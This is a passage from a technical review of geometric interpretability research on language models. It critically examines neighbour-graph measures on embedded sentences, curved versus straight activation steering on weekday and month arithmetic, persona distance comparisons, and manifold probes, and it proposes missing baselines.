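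In a further experiment, they grouped 5,000 photographs with 24 clustering methods and settings, and checked whether containment could identify the clusterings that best matched the true classes. Containment had a correlation of 0.91 with adjusted mutual information, a measure of agreement with the true classes, compared with 0.86 for the silhouette coefficient, a standard score based on distances within and between clusters. With the adjusted Rand index, another measure of agreement, the correlations were 0.63 for containment and 0.68 for the silhouette coefficient.

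*Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports that convexity correlates with how well image models match people's behaviour, both before and after fine-tuning. This is also a correlation, so a third property, such as how clearly a model separates familiar objects, could explain both the convexity and the match with people.

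### Sentences sorted into seven tiers

Zhao applied coherence, stretch, containment and walks to one small dataset of sentences. The sentences belong to seven ordered tiers called Collapse, Striving, Conflict, Activation, Growth, Clarity and Unity. A typical Collapse sentence is "I feel worthless no matter what I do", and a typical Unity sentence is "There is no meditator, only meditation". Zhao embedded the sentences with four models: BGE, MPNet, MiniLM and Qwen.

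The dataset is probably the set of 636 sentences from Zhao's *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025). Both papers use the same tiers, and linear probes on BGE embeddings predict the sentences' scores, from −5 to 5, almost equally well in each (R² of 0.79 and 0.78). In the earlier paper, Zhao shuffled the labels 200 times, and no probe trained on shuffled labels did as well as the real one. The embeddings therefore contain information about the tiers, and the geometric measures are meant to show how that information is arranged.

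The table gives the share of links that join sentences a given number of tiers apart, with k = 30. The chance values assume that all tiers are the same size.

| Tiers apart | Chance | BGE | MPNet | MiniLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same tier) | 14% | 44% | 42% | 37% | 45% |
| 1 | 24% | 26% | 24% | 24% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 17% | 18% | 19% | 17% |
| 3 or more | 41% | 13% | 16% | 18% | 14% |

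(MiniLM's published shares add up to only 97.6%, so one of them is probably a misprint.)

Links within a tier are about three times as common as chance predicts. With k = 10, which keeps only the closest neighbours, the share of links within a tier rises to between 44% and 55%. Tiers of unequal size would raise the share expected by chance, but one tier would need to contain almost two-thirds of the sentences to bring it to 44%, if the other six were equal in size.

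The tiers are at least roughly in order. Among the links that leave a tier, 38% to 47% go to an adjacent one, compared with 29% by chance, and links across three or more tiers are much rarer than expected. As a share of all links, those between adjacent tiers are almost exactly as common as chance predicts, because links within tiers make up much of the total.

It is less clear what the neighbours have in common. Some sentences in the same tier vary one idea, such as "I am comfortable saying I don't know" and "I allow not knowing, without creating false answers", both labelled Growth. Such sentences would be neighbours even in a model that encoded only their subject. Zhao also notes that the higher tiers may use more contemplative phrasing, so the order could partly reflect style. A baseline that shuffles labels between whole families of similar sentences would address the repetition of ideas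 but not the difference in style.

### Stretch close to that of random points

The table compares Zhao's stretch values with those expected of random points, using the earlier rough calculation with 636 points and 100 effective dimensions.

| k | Mean stretch, four models | Predicted for random points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.35–2.41 | 2.1–2.5 |
| 15 | 2.12–2.16 | 1.8–2.2 |
| 20 | 1.97–2.02 | 1.7–2.1 |
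| 30 | 1.82–1.85 | 1.6–1.9 |

All measured values fall within the predicted ranges. The four models have nearly identical stretch, although they differ clearly in coherence. This would make sense if stretch depended mainly on the number of sentences and on k, which were the same for all four.

The medians support the same conclusion. In BGE, the median falls by 0.11 between k = 15 and k = 20, and then by 0.39 between k = 20 and k = 30, while the mean falls by about 0.15 each time. The larger drop in the median would occur if the values clustered around whole numbers of links and the typical route changed from three links to two. The overall stretch provides no evidence that the embeddings are curved, though none of this proves that they are flat.

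Zhao also reports that, for all four values of k in BGE, pairs within a tier have a lower stretch than pairs from distant tiers. This comparison is more useful, because overall stretch cannot explain a difference between groups. However, sentences in the same tier are more often directly linked (which gives a stretch of exactly 1) or share a neighbour, so clusters in a flat space would produce the same pattern.

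### Routes inside the tiers

The following containment values are for k = 30 and count the end points of each route.

| Tier | Containment, BGE | Routes that never leave, BGE | Containment, Qwen | Routes that never leave, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 0.95 | 85% | 0.95 | 86% |
| Striving | 0.91 | 73% | 0.91 | 73% |
| Conflict | 0.83 | 53% | 0.87 | 62% |
| Activation | 0.92 | 77% | 0.88 | 65% |
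| Growth | 0.78 | 35% | 0.80 | 41% |
| Clarity | 0.91 | 75% | 0.93 | 81% |
| Unity | 0.95 | 84% | 0.97 | 90% |

In a random graph of this size with seven equal tiers, containment would be about 0.7, and about 15% to 22% of routes would never leave their tier. Growth's containment of 0.78 in BGE is therefore only slightly above the baseline, whereas Collapse and Unity are clearly above it.

The routes are also very short. In BGE, 65% of Growth routes leave the tier, but containment is only 0.22 below 1, about a third of 0.65. The ratio is close to one third in every row for both models. This would be expected if most routes had only one sentence between their ends, because a route that left the tier would then have one of its three points outside it. A mixture of longer routes could give the same ratio. At k = 30, containment may therefore depend largely on whether two sentences in a tier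 share a neighbour from that tier.

Zhao concludes that the highest and lowest tiers are stable, convex-like regions, with a transition corridor between them. But the end tiers of any ordered series border only one other tier, so paths have fewer ways to leave them. Containment also varies among the middle tiers. In BGE, Activation is at the centre of the order but has higher containment than Striving or Clarity. Comparing each tier with artificial groups of the same size and position in the order would show whether the end tiers are unusual for their position.

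### Walks that stop at the top tier

Zhao's greedy walks start in the three lowest tiers and stop on reaching Unity. All of them reached it, taking an average of 48.5 steps in BGE and 55.4 in Qwen. On the way, 98.5% of the BGE walks passed through Activation and 95.8% through Growth, compared with 92.8% and 82.3% in Qwen. Zhao concludes that the middle tiers form a corridor and that "navigability" is an intrinsic property of the space.

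The 100% success rate follows largely from the rules. A walk that cannot revisit sentences eventually runs out of sentences outside Unity, so it must reach Unity unless it hits a dead end or the limit on steps. Zhao interprets this figure as showing only that the graph is connected.

The results were identical for k = 15 and k = 30 because a greedy walk moves to the nearest unvisited neighbour, and the extra links at k = 30 lead only to sentences further away. Those links would matter only if the walk had already visited all the closer neighbours of its current sentence, so the identical results are not evidence of robustness.

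If the labels were random, with seven equal tiers of about 91 sentences, a walk would reach its first Unity sentence after about seven steps, and would pass through both Activation and Growth beforehand only a third of the time. The real walks took about seven times as long to reach Unity. Unity is evidently separate from the tiers where the walks began, which agrees with the coherence results but weakens the case that the space is easy to navigate.

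The length of the walks can also explain why they pass through the middle tiers. If Unity were a separate cluster and the other six tiers were completely mixed, a walk that took 48 steps among those six would have a 99.98% chance of visiting Activation. Even ten steps would give an 84% chance. High passage rates are therefore compatible with either a corridor or a long walk through unordered sentences.

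The walks are also not independent. The rule is deterministic, so two walks that reach the same sentence usually follow the same route from there, unless one of them has already visited part of it. Walks from hundreds of starting points could therefore reach Unity through only a few final sequences.

A better test would make each tier the target in turn. Walks from Collapse that stop at Growth should rarely reach Clarity or Unity first if the tiers lie in order, but should often do so if the tiers are mixed.

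The guided walks provide even less support for a corridor, because their rule favours moderate gains in predicted score and so tends to lead through the middle tiers. Zhao recognised that the rule might create the pattern, so he added greedy walks, which remove the influence of the scores. The greedy walks still need a baseline. The appendices use shuffled scores to check the probe's direction, but contain no shuffled-label control for either kind of walk.

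### Gaps between sentences

Zhao says the small dataset is the main limitation, because "missing intermediate points" can cause abrupt or unnatural transitions. One guided walk jumps from "I am not replaceable in my own life" (Growth, score 0.95) to "I could stay here forever, yet time doesn't pass" (Unity, score 4.20), then returns to Growth at 0.70.

More sentences would fill some of these gaps and make the routes more reliable, but they would not correct the stopping rule of the greedy walks or supply the missing baselines. Sparse data affects the link counts least, because they require only lists of neighbours. The counts support the claim that sentences from the same tier tend to be neighbours and sentences from distant tiers rarely are. To test whether state of mind is the reason, several writers could cover the same subjects in the same style at every tier, so that differences in topic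 or tone could not explain the pattern.

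## Experiments that move a model's activations along a path

A path can describe the data accurately even if the model doesn't use it in its computation. Llama-3.1-8B's representations of months, for example, form a circle, but the model adds months like ordinary numbers. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 units at layer 18, which the model also uses for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

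To find out whether the shape formed by a model's activations affects its output, a researcher has to change the activations while the model runs and observe the result. Changing them this way is called steering. The usual method adds a fixed vector, which moves the activation in a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager, Kowal and colleagues, May 2026) compares this with moving it along a curved path that follows the data.

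### Curves through averaged activations and outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B four kinds of simple addition question.

| Task | Example | Possible answers | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | The day four days after Monday | 7 | 49 |
| Months | The month four months after January | 12 | 84 |
| Letters | The letter two places after M | 24 | 48 |
| Ages | Bob's age, if Alice is 7 and he is 5 years older | 91 | 909 |

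They fitted a curve to the activations in four steps.

1. Record the activation of the last token at layer 28 of 32, where the model is about to answer.
2. Reduce it from 4,096 coordinates to 64 principal components.
3. Average the activations of all questions with the same correct answer, which gives one point per answer.
4. Draw a smooth curve (a cubic spline) that passes exactly through these averages in order.

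The curve is a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open line for letters and ages. The researchers supplied the order of the letters and ages themselves, but took the order of the weekdays and months from the angles of their averages in the first two components.

They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one per possible answer and one for everything else. The distance between two lists p and q is the Hellinger distance:

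d(p, q) = √(½ Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

It is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. The outputs for weekdays also form a loop, because the model puts most of the probability on the correct day and some of the rest on the days next to it.

To compare the routes, they chose up to 50 pairs of start and end values per task and marked 50 points along each route. At each point, they replaced the activation and let the model finish its calculation, averaging the outputs over 16 questions. They then measured how far the output was from the nearest point q on the output curve,

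departure = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

and added up the 50 values. A low total means that the outputs resemble those the model gives without intervention.

| Task | Correlation with output distance, curved | Correlation, straight | Total departure, curved | Total departure, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
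| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The first two columns of figures compare distances between activations with distances along the output curve. The last two come from the interventions, in which the departure from natural outputs was on average 2.8 times lower on the curved route than on the straight one. The size of the effect varies by task. The weekday totals, divided over 50 points, correspond to an overlap Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) with natural outputs of about 0.99 on the curved route and 0.98 on the straight one. For ages, the overlaps are about 0.90 and 0.76.

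### From Monday to Thursday

On a curved path from Monday to Thursday, the model's most likely answer changes from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Wurgaft and colleagues found that on straight paths, probability jumps between days that are not adjacent, which they call "teleportation". Near the middle of a straight path, words unrelated to weekdays sometimes become more likely than any single day.

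A straight route across the inside of a flat ring would not produce the jump. Suppose the seven averages lie evenly around a circle, and each day's score is the dot product of the activation with that day's average. The straight line from Monday to Thursday passes through the directions of Tuesday and Wednesday, so each of them becomes the most likely answer in turn.

The jump does appear if each day has a separate direction at right angles to all the others. Halfway along the line, the activation is then an equal mix of Monday and Thursday, with no component along the directions for Tuesday and Wednesday. The table gives the probabilities at the halfway point in both cases, assuming the model gives the answer a probability of 91% at each average.

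| Arrangement of the days | Route | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ring | Straight | 11% | 36% | 36% | 11% | 6% |
| Flat ring | Curved | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Separate directions | Straight | 38% | 5% | 5% | 38% | 15% |
| Separate directions | Curved | 2% | 42% | 42% | 2% | 12% |

The real averages probably lie between these extremes, forming a ring in two dimensions and also differing in others. The jumps are therefore evidence that straight routes miss the intermediate days, but they do not show that the days form a ring. The curved route gives an orderly sequence in both arrangements.

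### An order built into the curve

The curved route is orderly in both arrangements because it passes exactly through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, and an activation typical of questions whose answer is Tuesday should make the model answer "Tuesday". The straight route does not pass through these averages. This explains part of the difference in departure, whatever the shape of the data.

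The high correlations have a similar weakness. If the 24 letters had perpendicular activations of equal length, with no alphabetical order, and the model always gave the correct letter with certainty, the average activations would all be equally far apart, and so would the outputs. A curve drawn through either set in alphabetical order would have steps of nearly equal length, so distances along the two curves would have a correlation close to 1. Straight-line distances would all be equal, so they could not correlate with anything. The contrast between 0.999 and a much lower value can therefore arise without any order in the activations.

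The lower figures are better evidence of order. If ages had no order in the activations, the straight-line correlation would be about 0 instead of 0.36. Gupta and colleagues found separate evidence for the order of the weekdays by searching for the shortest closed tour of the seven averages. Of the 360 possible tours, the shortest followed the calendar in every case they checked.

A stricter test would leave some answers out when fitting the curve. If the days lie on a ring, a curve fitted without Wednesday should still pass close to Wednesday's average activation between Tuesday and Thursday, and the model should answer "Wednesday" there. If each day has its own direction, the model would be unlikely to answer "Wednesday" anywhere along the curve. Ages would suit this test better, because leaving out every second age would still leave about 45 averages.

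### Searching for activations that match an output path

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They took 20 points along the output curve, for example from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would produce those outputs. The search started with a path along the straight line and adjusted its ten control points, without using the fitted activation curve, until the model's outputs matched the targets as closely as possible.

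They scored each resulting path by

R² = 1 − Σ(distance to the curved route)² / Σ(distance to the path's own average)²

which is 1 for a path that lies exactly on the curved route.

| Task | R² of the path found by the search | R² of the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

This partly answers the objection about labelled averages. The search could vary 32 components but had to match only eight probabilities for weekdays, so many different activations could in principle have given the same outputs. The search still ended up nearer the curved route than the straight line, which suggests that such outputs are easiest to produce near the natural activations.

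However, the targets are still averages over labelled examples, this time of outputs. A search for an activation that produces Tuesday's typical output should find Tuesday's typical activation, even if the days have separate directions. The 32 components are also the first half of the 64 in which the researchers fitted the curve, so the method could not search elsewhere. Finally, the score ignores any part of the path outside the few directions in which the curved route extends.

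For three of the tasks, they also added a penalty to keep the search away from unusually long vectors, which they call a possible "shortcut". Other solutions evidently exist, at least for months, letters and ages. An unpenalised search through all 4,096 coordinates from several starting points would show how common these solutions are.

### One formula for the three routes

The study treats the straight route, the curved route and the route found by the search as shortest paths under three different metrics. The metric is the ordinary Euclidean one for the straight route and a pullback metric based on the output for the route found by the search.

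For the curved route, the metric depends on the density p of natural activations. The cost of a step is its length multiplied by

1/√(αp + β)

where α and β are constants. With α = 1 and β = 0.01, a step costs about 1 per unit of length where the density is 1, and 10 where there are no activations at all. A detour through populated regions is then worthwhile even if it is several times as long as the direct route.

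The language experiments took the curved route from the spline and did not search for the shortest path under this metric, which may be different. If the days are separate clusters with empty space between them, the curved route from Monday to Thursday crosses three gaps that are long under this metric, while the straight route crosses only one.

### Grids learned from the prompt and a simulated car

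The same method also worked on planted graphs like those described earlier. The order of weekdays appears in the training data, but the model could learn these graphs only from its prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues used a 5 × 5 grid and a 9 × 9 cylinder of nouns such as "film" and "rain", with prompts of 2,048 words. They used each place's known position in the graph to fit a surface through the average activation for each place.

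Distances along this surface had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the corresponding surface of outputs, for both the grid and the cylinder. Straight-line distances had correlations of 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder. Moving vertically along the surface changed the row of the model's predicted position but not the column, and moving horizontally changed the column but not the row. Along straight routes, the predicted position again jumped from the start to the end.

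This is useful evidence that steering can control two properties separately, but the researchers again supplied the positions of the averages, so it has the same weakness as the one-dimensional tasks. *Context Is King* (2026) finds that a rule in the prompt can impose a new order even on familiar concepts such as days, moving their activations away from the usual arrangement. A curve fitted to one kind of prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

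The last experiment used Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car must build up momentum to leave a valley. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a network to predict the next picture from the previous one and the driver's action. One part of the network turns each picture into 64 numbers. They averaged these numbers for each position of the car and fitted a curve through the averages.

Along the curved route between two positions, the network generated images of a car moving smoothly up the hill. Along the straight route, the car was blurred or its position was ambiguous, and then it jumped to the end position. A separate part of the network generates these images, so they are direct evidence that the two routes produce different outputs.

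In this task, the study's activation and output measurements are less independent, because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from the activation's distances to points on the fitted curve. Activations near the curve therefore match its probabilities by definition. Distances along the activation curve and the output curve had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. The reverse search reduced the average distance to the curve from 2.22 to 0.29, which is to be expected for the same reason.

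### A rerun with equal replacement

In the four language tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced only the 64 principal components on curved routes and kept the rest of each question's activation. On straight routes, they replaced the whole activation, which erased everything specific to the question. Some of the extra departure on straight routes could come from this loss rather than from the route's shape.

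In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) repeated the four tasks with the same 64-component replacement for both routes. They also tested their own route, which approximates the shortest path under a pullback metric. It uses a small network that learns distances between outputs, and it doesn't need labelled averages or a known order. Their departure scores are on a different scale from the earlier ones.

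| Task | Straight | Curved | Learned route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.0456 |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.0352 |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.5308 |

The curved route lost almost all of its advantage over the straight route. It did slightly better on weekdays and letters and slightly worse on months and ages. It still passed through 95% of the ages between the start and the end, so an orderly sequence did not guarantee more natural outputs.

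The rerun is not decisive, because neither route changed the weekday answers much. Even at the end of the route, the intended day was the most likely next token for only 29% of weekday pairs. Oozeer and colleagues used the Instruct version of the model and reworded the questions, which may explain part of the difference from the original study. The results for months and ages are more informative, because the intended answer was always the most likely one at the end, though its probability was only 13% to 14%.

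The learned route was far more natural than both others on weekdays and months, but less natural on letters and ages. It replaced all 4,096 coordinates of the activation, so it too involved a different intervention. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge this and say the missing control is to test straight and curved routes through the full activation.

They also trained versions of their network on distances calculated from a neighbour graph of the activations, but these steered no better than the straight line. All their networks that used 64 components failed this way, including those trained on outputs, so the failure is not evidence against neighbour graphs in particular.

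### Steps instead of smooth transitions

In a post about their study, Wurgaft, Rager and Kowal argue that the match between activations and outputs is striking because moving along a path through activations could have produced "messy, unrelated changes" in behaviour. The match is less surprising at layer 28 than it would be at an earlier layer, because only a few layers remain before the output and the position they edited already holds the answer.

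Gupta and colleagues tested other places in the network with the same weekday questions. Steering the position where the answer appears had no effect until layer 18, where the model adds its two inputs, and reproduced the smooth transitions at late layers. They then steered the weekday named in the question at layer 2, where about 70% of the interventions changed the answer as intended. Steering at this layer hardly changed the output near each day but changed it rapidly between days.

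On neutral sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", a small step along the ring of days changed the activations seven-eighths of the way through the network (layer 28 in Llama-3.1-8B) more when it was taken between two days than at a day's own position. The effect was 3.7 times as large between days in Llama-3.1-8B, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. We would expect a more even response if the positions between two days stood for intermediate values. This suggests that later layers treat the ring as seven separate states.

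Another experiment tested whether the model uses positions between days to represent the time of day. The prompts ended just before an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (about one minute). A straight shift of the same size in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", changed it by one to two hours.

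In sentences that were uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed close to the direction of one of the two days, so they did not fill the gaps either. They moved towards the centre of the ring as the odds became more even. At equal odds, their average distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than when the sentence was definite about the day. Wurgaft and colleagues found something comparable in Llama 3.1 70B when they added numbers to a weekday. Larger numbers made the model less certain, and the average activations for different ranges of numbers formed separate rings, with movement around a ring changing the day and movement between rings changing the certainty.

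Gupta and colleagues' explanation also has limits. Probabilities for the weekday names account for much of the uneven response, but some of it remained after they removed those words from the output. They also caution that a weak response to small changes may not reliably identify natural activations.

### When a straight line is enough

The straight and curved routes between a pair of averages start and end at the same points, so the curve has no advantage for someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" instead of "Monday", provided that both routes replace the same part of the activation. In Oozeer and colleagues' rerun, straight and curved steering gave identical results at the endpoint on all four tasks. The curve can help only at intermediate settings, such as a moderate amount of a property.

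A straight line is also adequate over short distances. On a ring of seven days with radius 1, a straight line between neighbouring days stays within 0.10 of the ring, but between days three apart the gap reaches 0.78. *PersonaManifold* finds that straight and curved routes between personas nearly coincide in flat parts of the data.

Curved steering can include the straight kind as a special case. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of models that generate images from text, a network learns a path γ(z) for a concept of strength z. To raise the strength by α, the method adds

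γ(z + α) − γ(z)

to the activation. If the path is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, the difference is αw whatever the starting point, which is ordinary steering with a fixed vector. The data can therefore determine how much curvature a concept needs. A flexible path may also bend to fit noise, so it should have to beat the straight line on examples that it was not fitted to.

It is still uncertain whether curved paths help with abstract concepts. In the four language tasks, the answer is itself the concept and appears in the next token. Wurgaft and colleagues name refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as concepts to test next, and expect these to show up more subtly in behaviour. A model can be sycophantic over a whole conversation without any single word revealing it.

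## Direct comparisons with linear probes and straight-line distances

Curved paths and neighbour lists take more computation than linear probes and straight-line distances, so researchers need to know what the extra computation adds. A fair comparison uses the same activations and labels for both kinds of method, allows equal tuning of their settings, and scores them on a task with known answers.

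### Seven distances between personas

*PersonaManifold* compares seven distances by how well they predict behaviour. The researchers gave three open models about 2,000 persona descriptions, 1,500 from a synthetic collection and 500 of literary characters. The models answered 40 questions about everyday situations as each persona. Each persona was represented by one point, the average activation at the end of these answers minus the average without any persona.

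The researchers measured behaviour with a separate set of 150 questions. From the answers they built 10,000 triplets, each with an anchor persona, one that behaves similarly and one that behaves very differently. A distance measure is correct on a triplet if the anchor is closer to the similar persona than to the different one, so random guessing would score 50%. On a sample of 200 triplets, human judges agreed with the behavioural labels 86% of the time.

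The study's own distance is a graph distance with weighted links. For each persona, the researchers calculated how much its nearest neighbours vary in each direction. The less they vary in a direction, the longer a step in that direction counts. Mahalanobis distance works similarly but uses one set of weights for the whole cloud. UMAP and diffusion maps, like Isomap, use neighbour relations to build a map with fewer dimensions.

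| Distance | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 61.5% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| Euclidean | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| UMAP | 64.2% | 63.6% | 63.1% |
| Diffusion map | 65.0% | 64.5% | 63.7% |
| Isomap | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Weighted graph distance | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| *Variant: graph distance with Euclidean links* | 63.8% | 63.1% | 62.0% |

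The weighted graph distance is five to six points better than Euclidean distance in every model. The gain is still five points in Llama when the triplets use only multiple-choice answers, so it doesn't depend on the embeddings used to compare open-ended answers. Even the best distance gets almost a third of the triplets wrong, although the two candidate personas differ greatly in behaviour.

All the distances use the same activations and none learns directly from the triplets, but their tuning is less equal. The researchers chose the layer and the graph's settings by accuracy on 200 held-out personas. Other values of k lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points, so the choice of k can't explain the gain. The choice of layer matters more, since the weighted graph distance scored only 63.1% in Llama's layers 4 to 8. If the researchers chose the layer using their own distance, Euclidean distance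 might do better at another layer.

### How much of the gain comes from following the data

*PersonaManifold* treats the results as a series of steps, in which Mahalanobis distance weights directions unequally, Isomap accounts for curvature and the weighted graph does both. But Isomap drops the weights, measures routes through a graph and then flattens the result, so it does not build on Mahalanobis distance.

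The last row of the table isolates the effect of the route by using ordinary graph distance, with Euclidean link lengths and no flattening. In Llama, this beats straight-line distance by 1.7 points but does slightly worse than Mahalanobis distance, which uses no graph. Following the data without local weights therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the total gain. Adding those weights to the graph brings another 4.4 points.

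The study doesn't include a straight-line distance that uses the local weights, so we can't tell whether the weights need the graph to work or would do almost as well without it.

The gain is also uneven. The researchers divided pairs of personas into four groups by the ratio of weighted graph distance to Euclidean distance. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Ratio of the two distances | Euclidean | Weighted graph | Gain |
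|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 63.8% | 65.2% | 1.4 |
| Second quarter | 62.5% | 66.3% | 3.8 |
| Third quarter | 61.3% | 68.8% | 7.5 |
| Highest quarter | 58.9% | 70.6% | 11.7 |

Part of this pattern follows from the sorting. If two distances are proportional, they rank every triplet the same way, so a large gain is possible only where they disagree. The graph distance did not have to be right more often in those cases, so the fact that it was is the best evidence in its favour. However, the ratio does not measure curvature, because the weights on the links can also make it high for two personas on a flat surface who differ in an unusual direction.

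Fictional characters gained more than professional personas such as doctors and engineers (8.3 points against 5.3 in Llama).

### Two thousand points in about 20 dimensions

The personas have an estimated intrinsic dimension of 15 to 23, depending on the model and layer. By the earlier calculation, 2,000 personas give only 1.4 to 1.7 points per axis.

The graph compensates with a large k, five times the estimated dimension. In Llama, where that estimate is 22, each persona links to about 110 others. In the earlier example of an evenly filled cube, a neighbourhood of that size would span 88% of the width in 22 dimensions, so it is hardly local. Two personas without a direct link would usually share several neighbours, so most routes would pass through only one other persona. Such a route can't trace a curved surface in small steps, even if it predicts behaviour better than a straight line.

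The researchers checked whether uneven sampling could explain the Ollivier–Ricci curvature they report. This measure compares the neighbours of two linked personas. It is positive if the average distance needed to move one set of neighbours onto the other is shorter than the distance between the two personas, and negative if it is longer. Professional personas tended to have positive values and fictional characters negative ones. This difference remained within each of five groups of personas with similar density, and the correlation between density and curvature in Llama was only 0.08.

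Tight clusters also produce positive values, because their members share neighbours, so separate clusters in a flat space could give the same result. The check also covers only curvature, and the gain in accuracy does seem to depend on density. In a related test, the researchers used each distance to retrieve personas and scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right persona always comes first. In Llama, the score for personas in sparse regions rose from 0.43 with Euclidean distance to 0.57 with the weighted graph, but the score for those in dense regions rose only from 0.65 to 0.71.

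The study tested how stable the distances were under subsampling on two artificial surfaces, the Swiss roll and a sphere. The ranking of distances calculated from 10% subsamples agreed fairly well with the original ranking (Kendall correlations of 0.82 and 0.85). Both surfaces are two-dimensional, so these results, like the study's accuracy test on the Swiss roll, are a poor guide to 20 dimensions. Recalculating the triplet accuracy with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 personas would be more informative.

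### Steering between personas

The researchers also used the graph to steer from one persona to another. They found the shortest path, smoothed it and generated dialogues at ten intermediate points. The table compares this method with straight-line steering for pairs in the highest and lowest quarters of the distance ratio. Coherence is the average cosine similarity between responses at the same point. Smoothness is the share of steps at which a personality score moves towards its target. The first two rows are for Llama, and the last row gives the average rating from three people on a scale from 1 to 5.

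| Measure | Straight, high ratio | Graph path, high ratio | Straight, low ratio | Graph path, low ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Smoothness | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Naturalness | 3.18 | 3.91 | 3.65 | 3.72 |

One high-ratio pair was a conflict-averse paediatrician and a confrontational trial lawyer, each of whom had to respond to public criticism at work. Halfway along the straight line, the model's reply both welcomed and rejected the criticism. Halfway along the graph path, its reply accepted the valid points and asked for a meeting to present its evidence.

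Most of the improvement in coherence may come from passing through real personas. A path that jumped from one persona in the graph to the next, without smoothing, scored 0.67. The earlier steering curves through average activations had a similar weakness. A useful control would move each point on the straight line to the nearest real persona. Vector length is a less likely explanation, since a method that follows an arc between the two directions and avoids the shortening at the midpoint scored only 0.60.

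*Curveball Steering* (2026) found a similar pattern of gains on artificial data with known curvature. It compared straight and curved steering between two patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions. At high curvature, the curved method deviated a third as much as the straight method, and the difference shrank as the surface became flatter. These points had very little noise, so the surface is much easier to follow than a cloud of personas.

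### A linear probe that recovers a curve

*PersonaManifold* has no linear probe among its baselines. The Manifold Probe, by contrast, uses linear probes to recover a curved shape. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, starts from the fact that an ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the year. His method also learns the target. For a concept value z and activation x, it searches for a function f, weights w and a constant b that minimise

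Σ (f(zᵢ) − w · xᵢ − b)²

The function f must have mean 0 and variance 1, because otherwise setting everything to zero would give a perfect fit. Penalties discourage large weights and functions that bend sharply. The first solution is the function of z that a linear probe can read most accurately. The method then finds the next most readable function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

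In a second stage, ordinary regression finds the direction u in which each function changes the activation. The curve is

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

For the twelve months arranged in a circle, the Manifold Probe would find two functions, such as horizontal and vertical position, and combine them to recover the circle, so the researcher would not need to suspect a circle in advance.

Modell proves that if an activation is the sum of the concept's contribution and a remainder that is statistically independent of the concept, the method recovers that contribution exactly (up to a shift) with unlimited data. Real data may not meet this condition. For example, release dates are probably related to genre, in which case the recovered curve would include some information about genre.

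He applied the probe to Llama 2-7b with 29,503 songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020, and 17,381 places in the United States, using half of each dataset for training and half for testing. For release dates, the most readable function was almost the year itself, and an ordinary linear probe read it about equally well at every layer. After a rotation that makes the functions easier to interpret, the top five at layer 16 roughly separated the decades, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on test data. For places, the most readable function was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude, and many of the top 32 rotated functions identified individual states.

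To test whether the model uses the curve for dates, Modell added 100 times φ(z) to the activation of a title's last token, with z set to each year from 1950 to 2020. He did this for 1,400 works and measured the probability that the model would give a release date within two years of z. The effect was greatest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and had disappeared by layer 20. It also varied considerably with the target year.

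This is evidence that the recovered curve affects the model's answers. Modell compared steering along the curve only with no steering, so the result doesn't show that the curve steers better than a straight line. The obvious test would be to shift by the same amount along the ordinary probe's direction. The method also needs many labelled examples, perhaps tens of thousands for the largest models, unless the number of dimensions is reduced first.

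### Reading a curved shape with several linear probes

The best defence of linear methods is that a curved shape can lie inside a flat subspace, and Modell's results support it. A circle lies in a plane, and *Manifold Dimension Estimation via Local Graph Structure* (2025) gives the example of a three-dimensional sphere in six dimensions that fits within a four-dimensional flat subspace. If a shape lies in a d-dimensional flat subspace, d linear probes recover every coordinate, and a researcher can use their outputs to calculate any distance along the shape.

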